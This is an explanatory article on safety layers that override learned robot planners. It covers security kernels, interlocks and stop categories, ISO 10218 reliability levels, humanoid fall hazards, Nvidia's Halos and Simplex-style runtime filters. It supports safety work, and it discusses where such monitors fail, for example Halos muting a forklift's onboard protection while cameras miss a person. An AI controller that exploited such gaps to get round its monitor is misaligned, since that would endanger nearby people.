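# Robot safety layers that override AI planners, and what their intervention rates show

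## What is a safety layer, and why is it kept apart from the planner?

A safety layer is any mechanism in a robot that can stop, limit or change the controlling program's commands, whatever they are. It can be hardware, such as a switch that cuts motor power when someone opens a gate, or software, such as a short routine that compares every commanded speed with a maximum. Machines had both kinds long before neural networks controlled robots. Engineers now often leave the choice of motions to a learned planner (also called a policy), a model trained on examples of a task, and nobody can list in advance everything such a model will do.

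The most general planners of this kind are vision-language-action models (VLAs). *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes a VLA as a single network that maps an instruction in ordinary language and a stream of camera images to robot actions. If someone asks the robot to put a cup on a shelf, the network outputs joint motions. These are usually sensible, but that isn't reliable enough for machinery. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) calculate in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day.

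### One command, from camera to motor

Many robotics laboratories use the Franka arm, which has seven joints. They set it up in different ways, so the figures here come from several of their setups.

The top layer is the learned planner. In *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026), which uses a simulated Franka arm, the planner outputs joint positions in batches of 15, spaced a fifteenth of a second apart. By default, the arm carries out eight of them before the planner receives new camera images and computes the next batch. These updates come only about twice a second, so a gripper moving at half a metre per second travels about 27 centimetres between them.

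Below the planner is the motion controller, which runs far faster. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) puts a policy running about 10 times a second on one computer and a controller running about 1,000 times a second on another. *Tune to Learn* (2026) pairs a 50-per-second policy with a controller that computes a torque for every joint each millisecond:

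τ = Kp (q_des − q) − Kd q̇ + τ_ff

Here q_des is the joint position requested by the planner, q is the joint's actual position and q̇ is its speed. The stiffness Kp pulls the joint toward its target like a spring, the damping Kd slows it, and τ_ff is an extra torque. The formula has no term for nearby objects or people, so a target on the far side of a wall produces a torque toward the wall.

The torques go on to the arm's own control unit, where motor drives turn them into current. According to Franka Robotics' *Franka Control Interface Overview*, 1,000 times a second the unit receives commands and sends back measured positions, torques and detected collisions. The brakes, at the lowest level, hold the joints when the power is off.

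A safety layer can act at any point in this chain. *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026) places a small software bridge near the top, between the directing program and the arm. The bridge stops the arm and refuses further commands if the tracking error exceeds 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees), a command misses its 0.1-second deadline, the sensor data go stale, or the arm hasn't settled within three seconds of a motion. The directing program is pre-written code, not a VLA, but none of these checks depends on that. UniLabSim's *Hardware Safety Layers*, a guide for people moving trained policies onto real robots, calls for similar checks between the policy and the motor driver: rejecting any output that is not a finite number, clamping each joint target to its permitted range, capping the change from one step to the next, and switching to a safe state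 when new actions stop arriving.

Further down, the controller in *Tune to Learn* clamps its torques and lets them change by at most 990 newton-metres per second. The odd number probably comes from one level lower still. According to Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits*, a torque command that changes faster than 1,000 newton-metres per second makes the arm abort its motion at once. The arm also has a speed limit that tightens as a joint nears the end of its range. For the first joint of the current model, with d the remaining distance in radians, the highest permitted speed in radians per second is

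√(2 × 6.0 × d) − 0.66, and never more than 2.62.

That limit allows 1.79 radians per second when the joint is half a radian from the end, 0.44 at a tenth of a radian, and zero within the last 0.036 radians. The square root comes from the standard relation between speed and braking distance, so the limit allows only speeds from which the joint can still stop in time. Safety filters, programs that check each proposed action and replace an unsafe one with a safe one, extend the same idea to whole robots and their surroundings. The layer's safe set is the set of states from which it can still keep the robot out of harm.

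Missing messages also count as a fault. Franka Robotics' *Minimum system and network requirements* allows one millisecond for each cycle of command and reply, and the robot stops after 20 dropped messages in a row. Interlocks act on power and brakes to prevent or stop motion when a required condition, such as a closed gate, is not met.

An intervention is one continuous episode in which any of these mechanisms makes the robot do something other than what the planner commanded. Some changes to commands have little to do with harm. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* clips commanded rotations to 0.25 radians, and it cites controller errors and noise during training as reasons for limiting rotations. That clip could look just like a safety clamp in a log.

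### Why engineers keep it separate

The plainest reason to keep the safety layer apart from the planner is the planner's size. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model with 7 billion parameters, and π0.6, which is built on a 5-billion-parameter network. They argue that nobody can exhaustively specify, test or validate such a system in advance, because there is no fixed limit to the tasks and environments it will face.

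Testing alone is not a practical way to show that a planner has a very low failure rate. In *Critical System Properties*, John Rushby (1993), a computer scientist at SRI International, considers critical software in general. If a program has run n hours without failing, and there is no other reason to trust it, he puts the odds of another n failure-free hours at 50:50. Showing a failure rate of one in a billion hours would therefore take about 114,000 years of testing. A warehouse arm may not need a failure rate as low as an aircraft's, but retraining its planner produces a different program, so strictly speaking, the hours logged before retraining are evidence only about the old one.

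A safety layer made of fixed checks avoids much of this. UniLabSim recommends that engineers test the layer on its own before connecting anything to it. They should confirm that it rejects an invalid number and clamps an out-of-range joint target, then cut the policy's output mid-run and confirm that the controller enters its safe state. Engineers can repeat these tests after every change, and a new planner does not invalidate them. The tests show that the checks work, but not that they are the right checks.

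The last reason is speed. A controller running at 1,000 cycles per second completes about 67 cycles between two positions from a planner that produces 15 per second, and a check inside the control loop can act on any of those cycles. To run that fast, the layer has to be small as well as separate. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) notes that VLAs give no guarantee against hitting objects irrelevant to the task, and that some existing safety filters use a second large model to locate obstacles. That query takes too long for the control loop, so those filters run it only once, at the start, and lose track of anything that later moves.

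### Rushby's kernel

The idea of passing every command through a small, separately checked program came from computer security. In 1972 a panel on protecting classified data proposed a "reference monitor", a single mechanism between programs and data. It had to check every access, resist tampering, and be small enough to analyse completely, so that people could verify that it enforced its rules correctly. A security kernel is a stripped-down operating system that meets these requirements, so the rest of the software does not have to be trusted to follow the rules.

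In *Kernels for Safety?*, a 1986 symposium paper published three years later, Rushby (1989) asked whether the same structure could prevent accidents. He concluded that it can rigorously guarantee the absence of certain faults of commission, where a system does something it should not, but that it does not work for faults of omission, where a system fails to do something it should. As he later restated the argument, a kernel influences the software above it "only through the facilities it does not provide". If the kernel offers no way to open a valve while a hose is loose, and no other way exists, then no program above it can do so, however badly written. But the kernel cannot make that program open the valve when it should. Similarly, it can enforce the order "ready, aim, fire" but cannot ensure that the aim is accurate.

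*A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control* (Ammann, 1994) states that such a guarantee requires the safety rule to hold for every possible sequence of operations, from inside the kernel or outside it. This includes sequences that a malicious programmer might choose, and therefore any that a neural network might produce. The rule may also mention only quantities that the kernel controls. A speed limit of 2 radians per second on joint 3 can qualify, but a rule against handing a knife to a toddler can't unless another component identifies knives and toddlers for the kernel, and the guarantee is then only as reliable as that component.

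Ammann's traffic-light example also shows why a machine might need more than one safety layer. A separate hardware monitor already monitors the lamps and forces the junction into a safe flashing state when it detects a fault. It catches short circuits, which no software kernel could prevent, but it applies the same minimum of 2.6 seconds between conflicting greens to every junction. If a junction needs 6 seconds and the controller allows only 5, the monitor lets the error through, but a kernel inside the controller with that junction's settings would block it. A robot arm has the same tradeoff between a speed limit in its drives and a higher-level filter that has a map of the room.

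### Knight and Wika's rules

John Knight and Kevin Wika, at the University of Virginia, tried the idea on real machines. Wika and Knight (1994) assume in *A Safety Kernel Architecture* that a kernel will have to run alongside large amounts of unreliable software, and they propose verifying the kernel instead of all that software. Other designs called "safety kernels" offered protective services that worked only if a program called them. Knight and Wika, in *Generalized Implementation of Software Safety Policies*, call this a critical difference from Rushby's version, in which the kernel controls access to every device and enforces its rules regardless of what the application does.

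They wrote out the rules for two systems. One was an experimental neurosurgery device that used six superconducting magnets to steer a small magnetic seed through a patient's brain. If the seed moved faster than 2 millimetres per second, or the cameras lost it, the coil currents had to go to zero. No controller could receive a request beyond 100 amperes in either direction, and the X-ray dose for an operation had to stay under 100 millirem. The device needed 42 such rules, and the other system, the university's research reactor, needed 43. The machines had little in common, but their rules fell into the same general categories. The prototype kernel covered only the categories closest to the devices, because they reasoned that devices are what cause accidents. A year later, Wika concluded in *Safety Kernel Enforcement of Software Safety Policies* that a kernel can feasibly enforce a significant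 set of such rules.

Some of these rules require actions as well as forbidding them. One requires zeroing the coil currents, and a reactor rule requires adjusting the regulating rod at least once a second. A kernel can satisfy such rules only if it can act on its own, which is easiest where a simple action leads to a safe state. For an arm bolted to a bench, stopping is usually enough. Rushby gives aircraft flight control as an example where there is no safe alternative to normal service, and a humanoid robot halfway down a staircase is closer to that case.

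### People and refusals

A person who takes over from a robot does a different job from a safety layer. A supervisor can notice that the robot is about to tidy away someone's medication, which a speed limit would not prevent, but needs time to notice and may be looking elsewhere. The emergency stop involves both the person and the safety layer. UniLabSim lists the operator's red button among the required components, and the circuit that cuts motor torque is part of the safety layer, but a person decides whether to press the button.

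Refusals built into the planner also differ from a safety layer. Developers can train a model to reject an instruction such as putting a soft toy on a hot stove, but the same network, using the same images, decides whether to refuse and how to move. If it mistakes the stove for a table, it won't refuse, and the robot will carry out the instruction. A safety layer is useful to the extent that it keeps working when the planner fails.

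### Guardrails outside, or safety by training?

In February 2026, Kim and colleagues, who work at two American universities, Amazon and NVIDIA, argued for a safety layer outside the model. They divide safety into three kinds: physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and limiting force; whether a decision makes sense in context; and whether people find the robot predictable and trustworthy. They say no mechanism wholly inside the model, or confined to one level of the robot's software, can cover all three. They propose independent monitors that feed two gates. A decision gate screens plans and can reject one or ask the user what was meant. An action gate adjusts commands just before they reach the motors. Nothing may bypass either gate, which matches the 1972 panel's second requirement.

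The paper's main example is a household robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks toward its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would make the robot stop while still holding the pan. In the paper's design, the monitor instead creates a keep-out zone that moves with the child, with a clearance of 1 metre rather than the 0.3 metres used for an ordinary collision risk. The action gate then slows the arm and reroutes it.

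Kim and colleagues present the opposing view that safe behaviour should come from the model itself. Training on human feedback already shifts models markedly toward what users intend, and advocates of this view want safety to be a main training objective from the start, so that the model's internal representations take account of it. This approach has considerable advantages, since a planner that never proposes a dangerous motion needs no abrupt correction, and training can address hazards that depend on meaning, which a physical filter cannot measure. The reply is that good average behaviour does not stop a bad output from reaching the motors. Real-world training data rarely contain catastrophes, and a deployed robot will meet situations unlike those it trained on (a distribution shift). For the robot that makes 100 mistakes a day, training that cut errors tenfold would be a large achievement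 but would still leave ten mistakes a day.

That reply seems decisive for physical limits, and advocates of training can accept it without giving up much, since a robot can have both training and a safety filter. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, the filter enforces safety, while training on varied demonstrations keeps the robot competent after the filter has pushed it off course. The case is much weaker for hazards that depend on what objects and situations mean. Kim and colleagues argue from structure and worked examples, not from trials, and their decision gate has to interpret things like stoves and children, which in practice probably requires another large model. They concede that such a model may share training data and design choices with the planner and so fail along with it, and that it may be slow, leaving the action gate to make cautious adjustments until it finishes. Experiments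 that Rushby cites found a similar problem of shared failure in software, where separately written versions of a program fail together too often for anyone to treat their failures as independent.

Some designers give up part of the independence to gain speed. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* uses the VLA's internal attention signals to find the object the robot is about to approach, and treats everything else in the scene as an obstacle. This is fast enough to run at every step, and with a lightweight tracker the filter can follow moving obstacles. However, it would not treat the planner's target as an obstacle, even if that target were a person's hand.

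## How do hardware interlocks and safety-rated controllers stop a robot?

The oldest safety layers on robots check simple conditions, such as whether a gate is open or a joint is turning faster than its limit, and nearly always respond by stopping the robot. They have no picture of the scene, whereas a filter that steers around obstacles first has to find them in a camera image. Most of the engineering effort goes into handling faults in the safety layer itself, such as a broken wire, a relay contact that has welded shut or a frozen processor.

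### From the button to the brake

Pressing the emergency-stop button beside a robot arm forces apart two pairs of electrical contacts. Each pair belongs to its own circuit, or channel, which normally carries current, so pressing the button interrupts both currents and stops the robot. Designers use the absence of current to signal danger so that a cut cable or loose plug also stops the robot. A light curtain, which is a row of infrared beams across an opening, similarly switches off two outputs when a hand breaks a beam.

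Both channels lead to a safety controller, a small computer separate from the one that plans motions. It typically has two processors that run the same checks and compare results. The controller triggers a stop if either channel goes dead. If only one does, and the mismatch outlasts a short permitted delay, the controller also blocks any restart until someone finds the fault. Many controllers also send brief test pulses down each wire, and a pulse that turns up on the wrong channel shows that two wires are touching. Without these checks, a dead channel could go unnoticed for years, leaving the robot dependent on the other one.

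The controller then triggers safe torque off in the motor drives. A drive turns a motor by switching transistors on and off thousands of times a second, in a pattern that makes a magnetic field rotate. Safe torque off blocks the switching signals, so the motor can't produce torque even if the planner and the motion controller keep sending torque commands. This closely fits Rushby's principle that a kernel works through what it does not provide.

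After the motors stop producing torque, a moving arm keeps moving and gravity still pulls on it, so the robot also needs brakes. Springs in each brake press friction surfaces together, and an electromagnet holds them apart while the power is on, so losing power applies the brake. The brake takes some tens of milliseconds to close. A load in free fall drops about 1.2 centimetres in 50 milliseconds, so when an arm is holding something heavy, designers often set the brakes to close before the torque is removed.

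Letting go of the button does not restart the robot. Someone normally has to reset the system and then deliberately start it again. ISO 10218-1, the safety standard for industrial robots, has a separate clause on restart interlocks and resets (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2025).

### Stop categories

The sequence above is a category 0 stop, which cuts power to the motors immediately and lets friction stop the arm. It needs very little to work, but each joint stops independently, so the arm can swing off its planned path. Stopping a moving joint also wears the brakes, which are built mainly to hold a still one.

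In a category 1 stop, the power stays on while the motors slow the arm, then shuts off once the arm is still. This is smoother and often quicker than cutting power immediately, but it needs working motors and a working motion controller. The safety controller therefore monitors the stopping time or the deceleration, and removes torque if the arm isn't stopping as it should.

In a category 2 stop, the motors slow the arm and then hold it in place with the power still on. The safety controller monitors the stationary arm and cuts the torque if it creeps. This suits a robot that has to pause whenever a person reaches in to take a part, and then resume work.

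A person triggers an emergency stop, usually because something has already gone wrong, and the stop must be category 0 or 1. A device such as a light curtain, floor scanner or gate switch triggers a protective stop, which can also be category 2 and may happen many times a day. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 adds a normal stop, for example for the end of a shift. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by Matthias Umbreit, a member of robotics standards committees, explains that this stop should not accidentally release the load and is also meant to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. Using the emergency stop to switch off a robot also adds stops to its log that were not emergencies.

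### Limits on speed, time and distance

With safely limited speed, a safety-rated circuit measures the robot's speed and stops the robot if it exceeds a set limit, whether or not a person is detected. ISO 10218 requires a reduced-speed function with a limit of at most 250 millimetres per second. People use it mainly when they stand next to the arm to teach it a motion. In *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, the control-systems maker KEBA welcomes a clarification that most robots must have their speed safely monitored in this mode. Setting the motion controller to a low speed would not satisfy that requirement, because a software fault in the controller could still make the robot move fast.

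A watchdog timer forces a stop if it reaches zero, so a working program has to keep resetting it. If the program freezes or the cable comes loose, the resets stop and the timer runs out. The Franka arm's rule about 20 dropped messages does the same job. A watchdog can detect a planner that has crashed, but not one that sends bad commands on time every millisecond.

Speed and separation monitoring goes further and sets how close a person may come while the robot is moving. The robot must be able to stop before the two can meet, even if the person keeps walking toward it. With v_h for the person's speed, v_r for the robot's, t_r for the time the safety system takes to react and t_s for the time the robot then needs to stop, the required gap is

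v_h (t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + ½ v_r t_s + margin.

Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards them at 1.0. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot takes another 0.3 to stop. In that time the person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres. The robot covers 0.10 metres before it starts to brake and 0.15 while braking, since under steady braking it averages half its initial speed. A margin of 0.20 metres allows for sensor error and for an arm that reaches out ahead of the body, bringing the total to 1.09 metres. If the scanner detects anyone closer than that, the robot has to slow down or stop.

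The person's own walking makes up well over half of the gap, so a delay widens it more than the robot's speed might suggest. Every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 centimetres. If the stop had to wait up to 0.53 seconds for the next update from the simulated Franka arm's planner, the gap could grow to about 2.5 metres.

Slowing the robot to 0.25 metres per second, with the same braking force, cuts its stopping time to 0.075 seconds and the required gap to about 0.51 metres. Many installations therefore use zones, so that the robot runs at full speed when nobody is near, slows when someone comes closer, and stops when they come closer still. The gap calculation depends on an accurate stopping time, which increases with a heavier load. ISO 10218-1 has a mandatory annex on how to measure stopping time and distance.

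### Permitting contact

When a job doesn't allow a one-metre gap, power and force limiting lets the robot touch people, provided that the contact stays below limits meant to prevent injury. IBF Solutions distinguishes two kinds of contact. In quasi-static contact, the robot clamps a body part, such as a hand against a table, and the person can't pull away. In transient contact, the robot pushes a body part that is free to move, such as a person's arm. ISO 10218-2 sets limits for both force and pressure. The force limits matter most for broad contact with the robot's arm or its padding, and the pressure limits matter most for contact with edges and tools.

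A simple model shows how a force limit becomes a speed limit. Treat the body part as a spring with stiffness k, and let μ be the combined effective mass, m_r m_h / (m_r + m_h), where m_r is the moving mass of the robot and m_h that of the body part. If all the energy of the impact goes into the spring, the peak force is

F = v √(μk).

When a robot with 8 kilograms of moving mass hits a hand with a mass of 0.6 kilograms and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, the force peaks at about 100 newtons at half a metre per second and about 200 newtons at one metre per second. Making the robot lighter barely reduces these forces, because the hand is already so much lighter than the robot. The calculation doesn't apply to a trapped hand, because the motors can keep pushing after the impact. In that case, the controller has to detect the force and stop the robot or back it off.

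Even with these safeguards, an arm's safety depends on what it is holding. A contact that is harmless with a rubber gripper may injure someone if the arm is holding a screwdriver. For reasons like this, ISO has dropped the term "collaborative robot" from the standard, since only an application, meaning a robot doing a particular job, can be validated as collaborative. Roberta Nelson Shea writes in *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025) that an application includes the tool on the end of the arm, the intended use, the task program and the workpieces. She is in charge of technical compliance at Teradyne Robotics, whose brands include Universal Robots, and took part in revising the standard.

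That definition is hard to apply to a robot controlled by a vision-language-action model, because a user can ask for a new task with a new object at any time, and the force and pressure limits depend on somebody having already examined the object. An integrator can still use power and force limiting, but probably has to restrict what the robot may pick up and enforce that restriction below the planner.

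### How reliable is reliable enough?

Engineers specify how often a safety function may fail dangerously, leaving the robot unprotected. ISO 13849, a standard for machine controls, has five performance levels, from a to e. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level in both standards corresponds to a range of probabilities of dangerous failure per hour. Performance level d and SIL 2 both require fewer than one such failure per million hours, or about 114 years of continuous running. Performance level e and SIL 3 are ten times stricter.

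Engineers calculate the figure from the known failure rates of the parts, the number of channels and the share of faults that the self-checks catch. Say each of two channels fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, and a check finds a dead channel within a day. The rate at which both fail independently on the same day is

(10⁻⁵)² × 24 = 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour,

or about two per billion hours. But if just 2% of failures hit both channels at once, through heat, damp or a shared design error, they add 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, more than 80 times as much. So once a system has two channels, nearly all the remaining danger comes from what the channels have in common.

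The old version of ISO 10218 required level d for safety functions across the board, along with an architecture in which no single fault may disable the function. The 2025 version assigns a default to each function. IBF Solutions lists these among others:

| Safety function | What it has to do | Default level | Dangerous failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | End all hazardous machine functions | Level c or SIL 1 | Under 3 per million hours at level c |
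| Protective stop | End the hazardous functions that protective devices cover | Level d or SIL 2 | Under 1 per million hours |
| Enabling function (a switch that a person must hold to permit motion) | Trigger a protective stop | Level d or SIL 2 | Under 1 per million hours |
| Reduced speed | Keep speed at or below 250 mm/s | Level d or SIL 2 | Under 1 per million hours |

The emergency stop probably has the weakest requirement because it is a backup. People rely on the protective stop to keep their hands safe each time they reach through a light curtain, while the emergency stop only helps if someone notices trouble and presses the button in time.

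A dangerous failure leads to harm only if somebody needs the safety function while it is broken. These figures don't measure how often that happens, so they are not accident rates.

### What changed in 2025

New editions of both parts of ISO 10218 came out in February 2025, replacing those from 2011. Part 1 covers the robot as the manufacturer sells it, and Part 2 covers the finished installation. According to Nelson Shea, Part 1 used to require only a few safety functions and now requires more than 20, and every robot manufacturer had gaps to fill. Much of the rest of the revision states explicitly what careful readers had inferred from the old version. The revision also adds cybersecurity requirements, which make sense because the safety layer's limits are set in software.

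The revision also divides robots into two classes. According to Jacek Taczała, a product manager for industrial robots at Mitsubishi Electric, Class I covers robots with a mass of up to 10 kilograms, a force of up to 50 newtons and a speed of up to 250 millimetres per second. These robots can't do much damage, and IBF Solutions says they usually need only level b. Nearly all other robots are Class II. Designers may depart from the default levels only after a more thorough, documented risk assessment.

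On 7 September 2026 the European Union listed both parts as harmonised standards under its Machinery Directive. A manufacturer that follows them can now presume its robot meets the legal safety requirements they cover. Nelson Shea expected the 2011 version to lapse in spring 2027. The standard is for workplaces that exclude the public and where the people nearby are working adults, so it doesn't cover a robot in a kitchen with a child.

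### When cutting the power is the hazard

All of the above assumes that a robot is safe without power. But a two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, and a category 0 stop cuts power to those motors. In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, Nathan Bivans argues that the resulting fall may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. Bivans is chief technology officer of FORT Robotics, which works on robot safety systems, so he has an interest in persuading readers that existing stops are inadequate, but the physics supports his point.

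Agility Robotics' newest humanoid, Digit 5, weighs 129 kilograms and stands 1.81 metres tall, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026). If a rigid, uniform pole of that height tips over from upright, its top hits the ground at

√(3 × 9.81 × 1.81) ≈ 7.3 metres per second,

nearly 30 times the reduced-speed limit for an industrial arm. At that mass the fall releases around 1,100 joules. A real humanoid would fold at the knees and hips and probably land more slowly, but it could still hit someone standing more than a metre away, including the person who pressed the button.

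Agility gave earlier versions of its Digit robot a category 1 stop. After someone presses the button, the motors keep their power until the robot can stop gently without falling over, according to heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. The company's release on Business Wire describes an emergency stop in general as immediately halting all movement, but a walking robot that stopped this way could fall. Agility also added a safety controller that meets performance level d, as Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports, and a protocol for carrying safety messages between devices over the robot's internal network.

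A category 1 stop gives weaker protection on a walking robot than on an arm. If an arm's controlled stop goes wrong, the safety controller can still cut the torque, but cutting the torque on a walking robot makes it fall. The walking robot's controlled stop also needs the battery, leg motors, balance sensors and balancing program to keep working for another second or so, and one of them may be what has failed. The simple, separately checked safety layer therefore depends on some of the most complicated software in the robot.

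### The robot that kneels

Agility's earlier Digit robots had to work behind physical barriers. The company unveiled Digit 5 on 15 September 2026 as a humanoid that can work near people without them. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, quotes Agility's chief business officer as saying that nobody can put 150 robots in a warehouse if each one needs its own plexiglass walls. Digit 5 uses cameras and other sensors to detect people, then moves out of the way, stops or lowers itself. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner. Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, said the response depends on what sort of human presence the robot detects.

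Kneeling lowers the robot's centre of mass and puts more of its body on the floor, so it should have a much shorter distance to fall if it then loses power. It is in effect a fail-safe manoeuvre, a prepared motion that ends in a state where an ordinary stop works again.

Kneeling takes time, though. If the robot in the earlier example needed one second to come to rest on its knees, instead of 0.3 seconds to stop, the required gap would grow from 1.09 metres to 2.56 metres. Agility's robot may kneel faster or slower than that, but any time near one second makes blind corners difficult, because the robot can't respond to a person its sensors can't yet detect. The robot also gives visual and audible signals before it moves, which may help people keep their distance.

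Digit robots had logged more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites by the launch. Those hours are useful evidence that the machines work, but most of them must come from robots behind barriers. Even if all of them had been among people, they would be too few to confirm a level d safety function, because a function that fails ten times as often as level d allows would still have about an even chance of running that long without a dangerous failure. The safety case for Digit 5 therefore has to rest on analysis of its design. Claims Journal cautions that legged humanoids remain less predictable and riskier near people than similar robots on wheels.

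### A standard still in draft

No finished standard specifies what an assessor should look for in such a design. Chitra Sethi, an editorial director at SAE Media Group, reported Agility's view that existing standards don't cover humanoids. ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which ISO defines as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The definition includes four-legged robots and machines that balance on wheels.

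The standard was still a committee draft in June 2026, out for consultation among experts. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) says work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put publication around mid-2028. Novanta, which takes part in the working group, says one of the main difficulties is making the standard clear enough to ensure safety without dictating how manufacturers achieve it. A parallel European project began in January 2026, according to DIN, the German standards institute. A second part, on installing these robots for particular jobs, is to follow separately.

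The draft does not cover homes and other non-industrial settings, robots under a person's direct remote control, or dangerous loads such as molten metal. The leaders of the American delegation come from Boston Dynamics, Agility and a robotics trade association, and the project leader works at Agility. Companies already selling these machines are therefore helping to decide what will count as safe. This is normal for ISO, and few other people know as much about falling robots.

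### What Halos adds

A safety layer needs something like a neural network to distinguish a person from a pillar, but safety engineers have tried to keep neural networks out of safety layers. The chipmaker Nvidia's Halos for Robotics attempts to combine the two. *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap* (Dotson, 2026) reported the launch on 22 June 2026 and named Agility as the first user.

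NVIDIA says the chip in its IGX Thor computer module has a "safety island" with its own power, clocks and connections, physically isolated from the processors that run the AI. The company rates the island as capable of SIL 3. This design puts the old separation between planner and kernel on one chip. A large network on the main processors can look for people while a small program on the island decides whether to stop the robot, and a crash on the AI side should not disable the island.

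Halos also includes a design that uses cameras mounted on the building. Software tracks people and vehicles across the camera feeds and reports events, such as a person entering a marked area. It discards events that arrive too late. A separate monitor checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike the training data, for instance after the lights dim. The program on the safety island can use these results to stop the robot, change its speed, or mute (temporarily switch off) its onboard safety functions.

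Nvidia's example of muting is an autonomous forklift loading a trailer. Its sensors mistake the trailer walls and cargo for obstacles, so it crawls or stops. With Halos, when the forklift is inside the trailer and the cameras detect nobody in the loading area, the island mutes the onboard safety system and the forklift works at full speed. If someone walks in, or the monitor reports that the images have become unreliable, the onboard system comes back on. TÜV Rheinland, a certification company, has inspected the concept.

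This would remove many unnecessary stops, but Nvidia's claim that safety and productivity "are no longer in tension" is too strong. While the onboard system is muted, a person the cameras miss loses the protection the forklift would have given. The SIL 3 rating applies to the island's electronics, not to how often the network fails to detect someone in a dark jacket. The fallback for unfamiliar images helps only when the monitor identifies them as unfamiliar.

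Before an event reaches the safety island, the software merges the views from several cameras and passes the event on only if its confidence is high. This helps avoid false alarms, but when the event is "a person has entered", a doubtful sighting may leave the forklift's own sensors switched off. Users can customise this logic, and it would be safer to act on much weaker evidence for events that should switch the sensors back on.

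Nvidia also runs an accredited laboratory that inspects how customers have built Halos into their products. The laboratory issues a certificate that the customer takes to an outside body such as TÜV Rheinland or UL Solutions for final certification. Agility has joined the laboratory and is using it to check Digit's safety software, AI components and cybersecurity against IEC 61508, ISO 13849 and ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions.

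## How does a software safety filter decide to override a learned planner?

A software safety filter checks where the planner's command would lead, and may replace it with another controller's command, a stop prepared in advance, or a slightly altered version of the original. A light curtain, by contrast, stops the robot whenever something breaks a beam, whatever the robot was about to do.

### Two controllers and a switch

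The Simplex architecture, developed by the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues, gives a robot two controllers and a decision module that monitors the robot and chooses which controller drives the motors. The advanced controller, here the learned planner, does the job well, but nobody has verified it. The baseline controller is simple enough to verify and doesn't have to be able to do the job, so one that can only brake is acceptable. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which still puts Simplex at the centre of its plan for controlling learned systems, calls this asymmetry between the controllers fundamental.

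The decision module has to act early because a moving robot can't stop instantly. The baseline controller may be unable to prevent a crash even when nothing has gone wrong yet. The states from which the baseline controller can prevent a crash are its recoverable region, and the planner keeps control only while its commands leave the robot inside that region.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, work this out for a small simulated rover crossing a field of round obstacles. Its top speed is 0.8 metres per second and it brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared, so from full speed it needs

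v² / 2a = 0.8² / (2 × 1.6) = 0.20 metres

to stop. The designers want another 0.20 metres to spare, and they add 0.01 for anything that juts out between two distance sensors. At full speed, then, the rover is recoverable only if it has at least 0.41 metres clear. Every tenth of a second the decision module simulates the planner's command one step ahead. If the rover would end up in an unrecoverable state, the baseline controller takes over, brakes to a halt, picks a safe direction at random and drives that way.

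Some systems need to look much further ahead. The same paper describes an artificial pancreas whose only emergency measure is to switch off the insulin pump. Insulin already in the patient's blood keeps acting after that, so the decision module has to simulate how blood sugar would change once the pump is off.

### Giving control back

In the original Simplex design, one unrecoverable command disabled the advanced controller until a person re-enabled it. This was safe, but a single bad command could end the mission. Handing control back as soon as the danger has passed isn't much better, because the planner may repeat the command and be overridden again a moment later.

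Phan and colleagues therefore use a stricter condition for returning control to the planner than for removing it. The rover's planner gets control back when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which is the 0.41 metres given above plus the distance the rover covers in five steps at full speed. For the pancreas, the decision module simulates the planner for ten steps and returns control only if none of them would trigger another switch. A poor return rule can waste time, but it doesn't make the system less safe, because the decision module still checks every command.

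In the "neural" part of the design, the planner keeps learning while the baseline controller drives the rover. It continues to propose actions, which the rover doesn't carry out, and a training program penalises the unrecoverable ones. The baseline controller took over in 456 of 10,000 runs. Phan and colleagues then tested the planner with the filter off, on 1,000 new starting positions. The planner produced an unrecoverable command in 100 of those runs before retraining and in 8 afterwards.

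*SOTER*, by Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, describes a decision module for a drone patrolling a simulated city. The module calculates whether any possible command could take the drone out of its safe region within the next two checking periods, and switches to a safe controller if so. It therefore doesn't need to predict what the planner will do. Looking only one period ahead would be too short, because a check might come just before the danger arises, and by the next check the safe controller would have no time left to act. This worst-case rule slows the drone somewhat. The drone flew a test course in 10 seconds with the unverified controller alone, which could lead to collisions, in 14 seconds with switching, and in 24 seconds with only the safe controller.

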